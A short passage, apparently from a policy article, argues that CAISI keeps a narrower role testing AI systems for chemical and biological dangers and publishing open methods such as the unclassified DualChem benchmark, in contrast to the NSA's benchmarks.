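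This leaves CAISI with a narrower but still useful job. Somebody has to test for chemical and biological dangers, which the 2026 order leaves out, and companies need public methods that their new auditors can use. DualChem is a good example of what the center can offer. Because the benchmark is unclassified, outside researchers can examine how the government measures a danger, whereas they would have to trust the government about the NSA's benchmarks.
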